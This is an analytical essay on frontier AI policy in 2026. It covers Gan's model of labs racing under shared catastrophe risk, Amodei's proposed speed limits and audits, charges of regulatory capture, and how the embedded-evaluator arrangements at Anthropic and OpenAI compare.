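Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate with a mathematical model how much a common limit on the speed of AI development would achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable.

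A one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize from 33 to 55 percent. But a catastrophe at any of the three labs would wipe out the value of all of them. Moving more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn, although it also means more months with dangerous models.

Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Let *N* be the number of labs and *r* the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much a lab prefers to get its money sooner. Let *κ* measure how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and let *π* be the prize's share of everything at stake. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least

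*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

If a rule sets the same pace for every lab, the required reduction is only *r*. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 7.5 percent and a prize worth half the total value.

| Reason to hurry | Racing lab | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier profits are worth more | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| The lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50% | 0 |
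| A lead improves its chance of winning the prize | 7.50% | 0 |
| Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | 8.25% | 0.25% |

A racing lab will therefore accept a month of delay only if it yields 33 times as much safety. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. A common rule removes that competition because all the labs reach the prize at the same time.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
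|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab holds back, two race | 35% at each racing lab | About 20 for the racing labs | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

One lab that adopts the slow pace alone achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own models adding less danger. If the two rivals kept racing at 50 percent, Gan's figures imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' response removes only about 4 more percentage points, because they slow down just a little. With one competitor almost out of the race, each has slightly less to gain from speed.

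This result partly supports both sides of the argument about pausing alone. A reduction of 18 percentage points would be very large, so a lone pause would not be pointless. But the lab would have only about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize, which few companies would accept. Gan's model also leaves out other ways a careful lab might influence its rivals, such as publishing safety research or persuading governments to act.

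Gan applies the model to the White House accord and concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would race faster, but the risk would still fall to about 54 percent, slightly lower than if one lab almost stopped. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work.

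### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that racing labs use half of it for capability research.

Gan then sets *κ* at the value that makes labs choose to spend that half. The model can therefore show how strong competitive pressure would have to be to explain labs moving that fast despite such a large shared danger, but not that competition makes real labs hurry.

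Gan tests several other assumptions:

- If racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent. The improvement is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.
- If racing labs need 36 months, the common rule extends this to 84.
- With only two labs, racing takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, it takes less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent.
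- If racing takes less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12 percent risk, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the assumed pace.
- If safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time, neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow down, because delay would only prolong the danger.

The last case matters most for policy. Amodei's essay depends on the same point, since he supports slowing down now only because he thinks researchers would use the time well.

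The 69 months should not be treated as a target. A lab spending 0.06 percent of its computing on capability research has almost stopped that research. It finishes in under six years only because its total computing power has by then grown nearly 2,900-fold, and such growth is hard to imagine in an industry that has nearly stopped improving its product. Gan's common rule also maximizes the labs' own expected value, so it leaves out the benefit of earlier medical advances to patients and the harm of a catastrophe to people outside the labs. The finding that a common rule achieves more than one lab's restraint is more reliable than any of the exact figures.

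### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

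The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Four 90-day waits would total about a year, the maximum delay in Gan's milder common rule.

Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, and is asking for a law that would impose a delay four to six times as long on everyone. Given the payoffs described earlier, one would expect this from a lab that takes the danger seriously but can't risk falling far behind.

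VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders said that labs should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. However, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies might want rules that would secure their position and keep out new competitors.

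The proposal's terms give this charge mixed support. A waiting period for the strongest models would burden the leading labs most, and a newcomer with a weaker model might not have to wait at all. In Stigler's example, by contrast, truck weight limits burdened the railroads' new competitors.

On the other hand, an equal delay for every lab protects whichever lab is ahead. A lab with a three-month lead would still have it after every lab had waited three months, and in November 2026 that lab might well have been Anthropic. Audits and resident evaluators also cost small companies proportionally more, unless the law exempts them, as California's SB 53 largely does. No one could say whom the law favors until legislators decided who must wait and who is exempt.

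### Terms for the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside a lab. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement under Amodei's plan on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI announced its own in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff from METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
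| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's influence on reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organization, METR, broad access, while OpenAI's gives four organizations more specific tasks. The four groups have different skills. Apollo, for instance, tests whether models deceive people, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. But a problem that falls outside every agreed scope could go unnoticed. An evaluator with an employee's access is more likely to come across it by chance. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

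A lab could reasonably use its power to redact to hide a method that a thief could copy, but it could also treat almost everything about how it trains a model as confidential and leave readers with a conclusion but little of the evidence. Anthropic's promise to keep its redactions narrow is somewhat more reassuring than OpenAI's broader category, though outsiders can't easily check either one.

Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. If assessors find a serious fault two weeks before a release and agree to wait a month before publishing, customers will already be using the model when the report comes out. OpenAI can only request a delay, but assessors who want to keep their access may find it hard to refuse.

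Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let their assessors in. An assessor can report that a lab ignored a warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June, but the right to publish doesn't give the assessor the power to stop a test.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends outside evaluation that does not depend on a developer's cooperation or money. It draws on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and after decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust had replaced independent checking. Evaluators who spend years working alongside a lab's staff could become similarly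 trusting. But unlike Boeing's certifying employees, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work for other organizations and can publish what they find.

### Whether OpenAI followed Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement came about nine weeks after Amodei's commitment, seven weeks after the accord and one month after Anthropic brought in METR. This timing is consistent with OpenAI imitating Anthropic, but also with both companies responding to the accord and the year's incidents.

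The form of OpenAI's arrangement is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced it. The accord asked only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could have hired a firm for an occasional review. Instead, OpenAI chose assessors who work inside the company, called them "embedded" as Amodei had, and included METR, the organization he had named as an example.

Amodei describes one way this kind of influence might work. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, so the account is plausible. But he gives no figures, and he has an interest in believing that his company's example works.

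OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to invite outside assessors. After the break-ins and the warnings it had ignored, an independent assessor could help it regain trust. It was also used to working with outside testers. METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach on August 26, more than two weeks before Amodei's essay, so OpenAI already knew, independently of Anthropic, that METR was interested in its work.

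Most likely, the incidents made OpenAI want more outside scrutiny, and Anthropic's example helped determine what kind. The date when OpenAI began negotiating with its assessors would help test this. If serious talks about giving assessors access inside the company started before September 12, Amodei's essay can't have prompted them. If they started soon afterward, and OpenAI's contract with METR reuses terms from Anthropic's, the case for imitation would be much stronger.

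Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord and accepted the same request for outside evaluators, so their behavior offers another test. If all three bring in ordinary auditors at about the same time, the accord is the most likely cause. If Meta acts well before Google and xAI, its own security incident may have mattered more. If a company with no recent scandal gives outsiders employee-like access and gives up its veto over their reports, Anthropic's example would be the best explanation, because the accord requires neither step.
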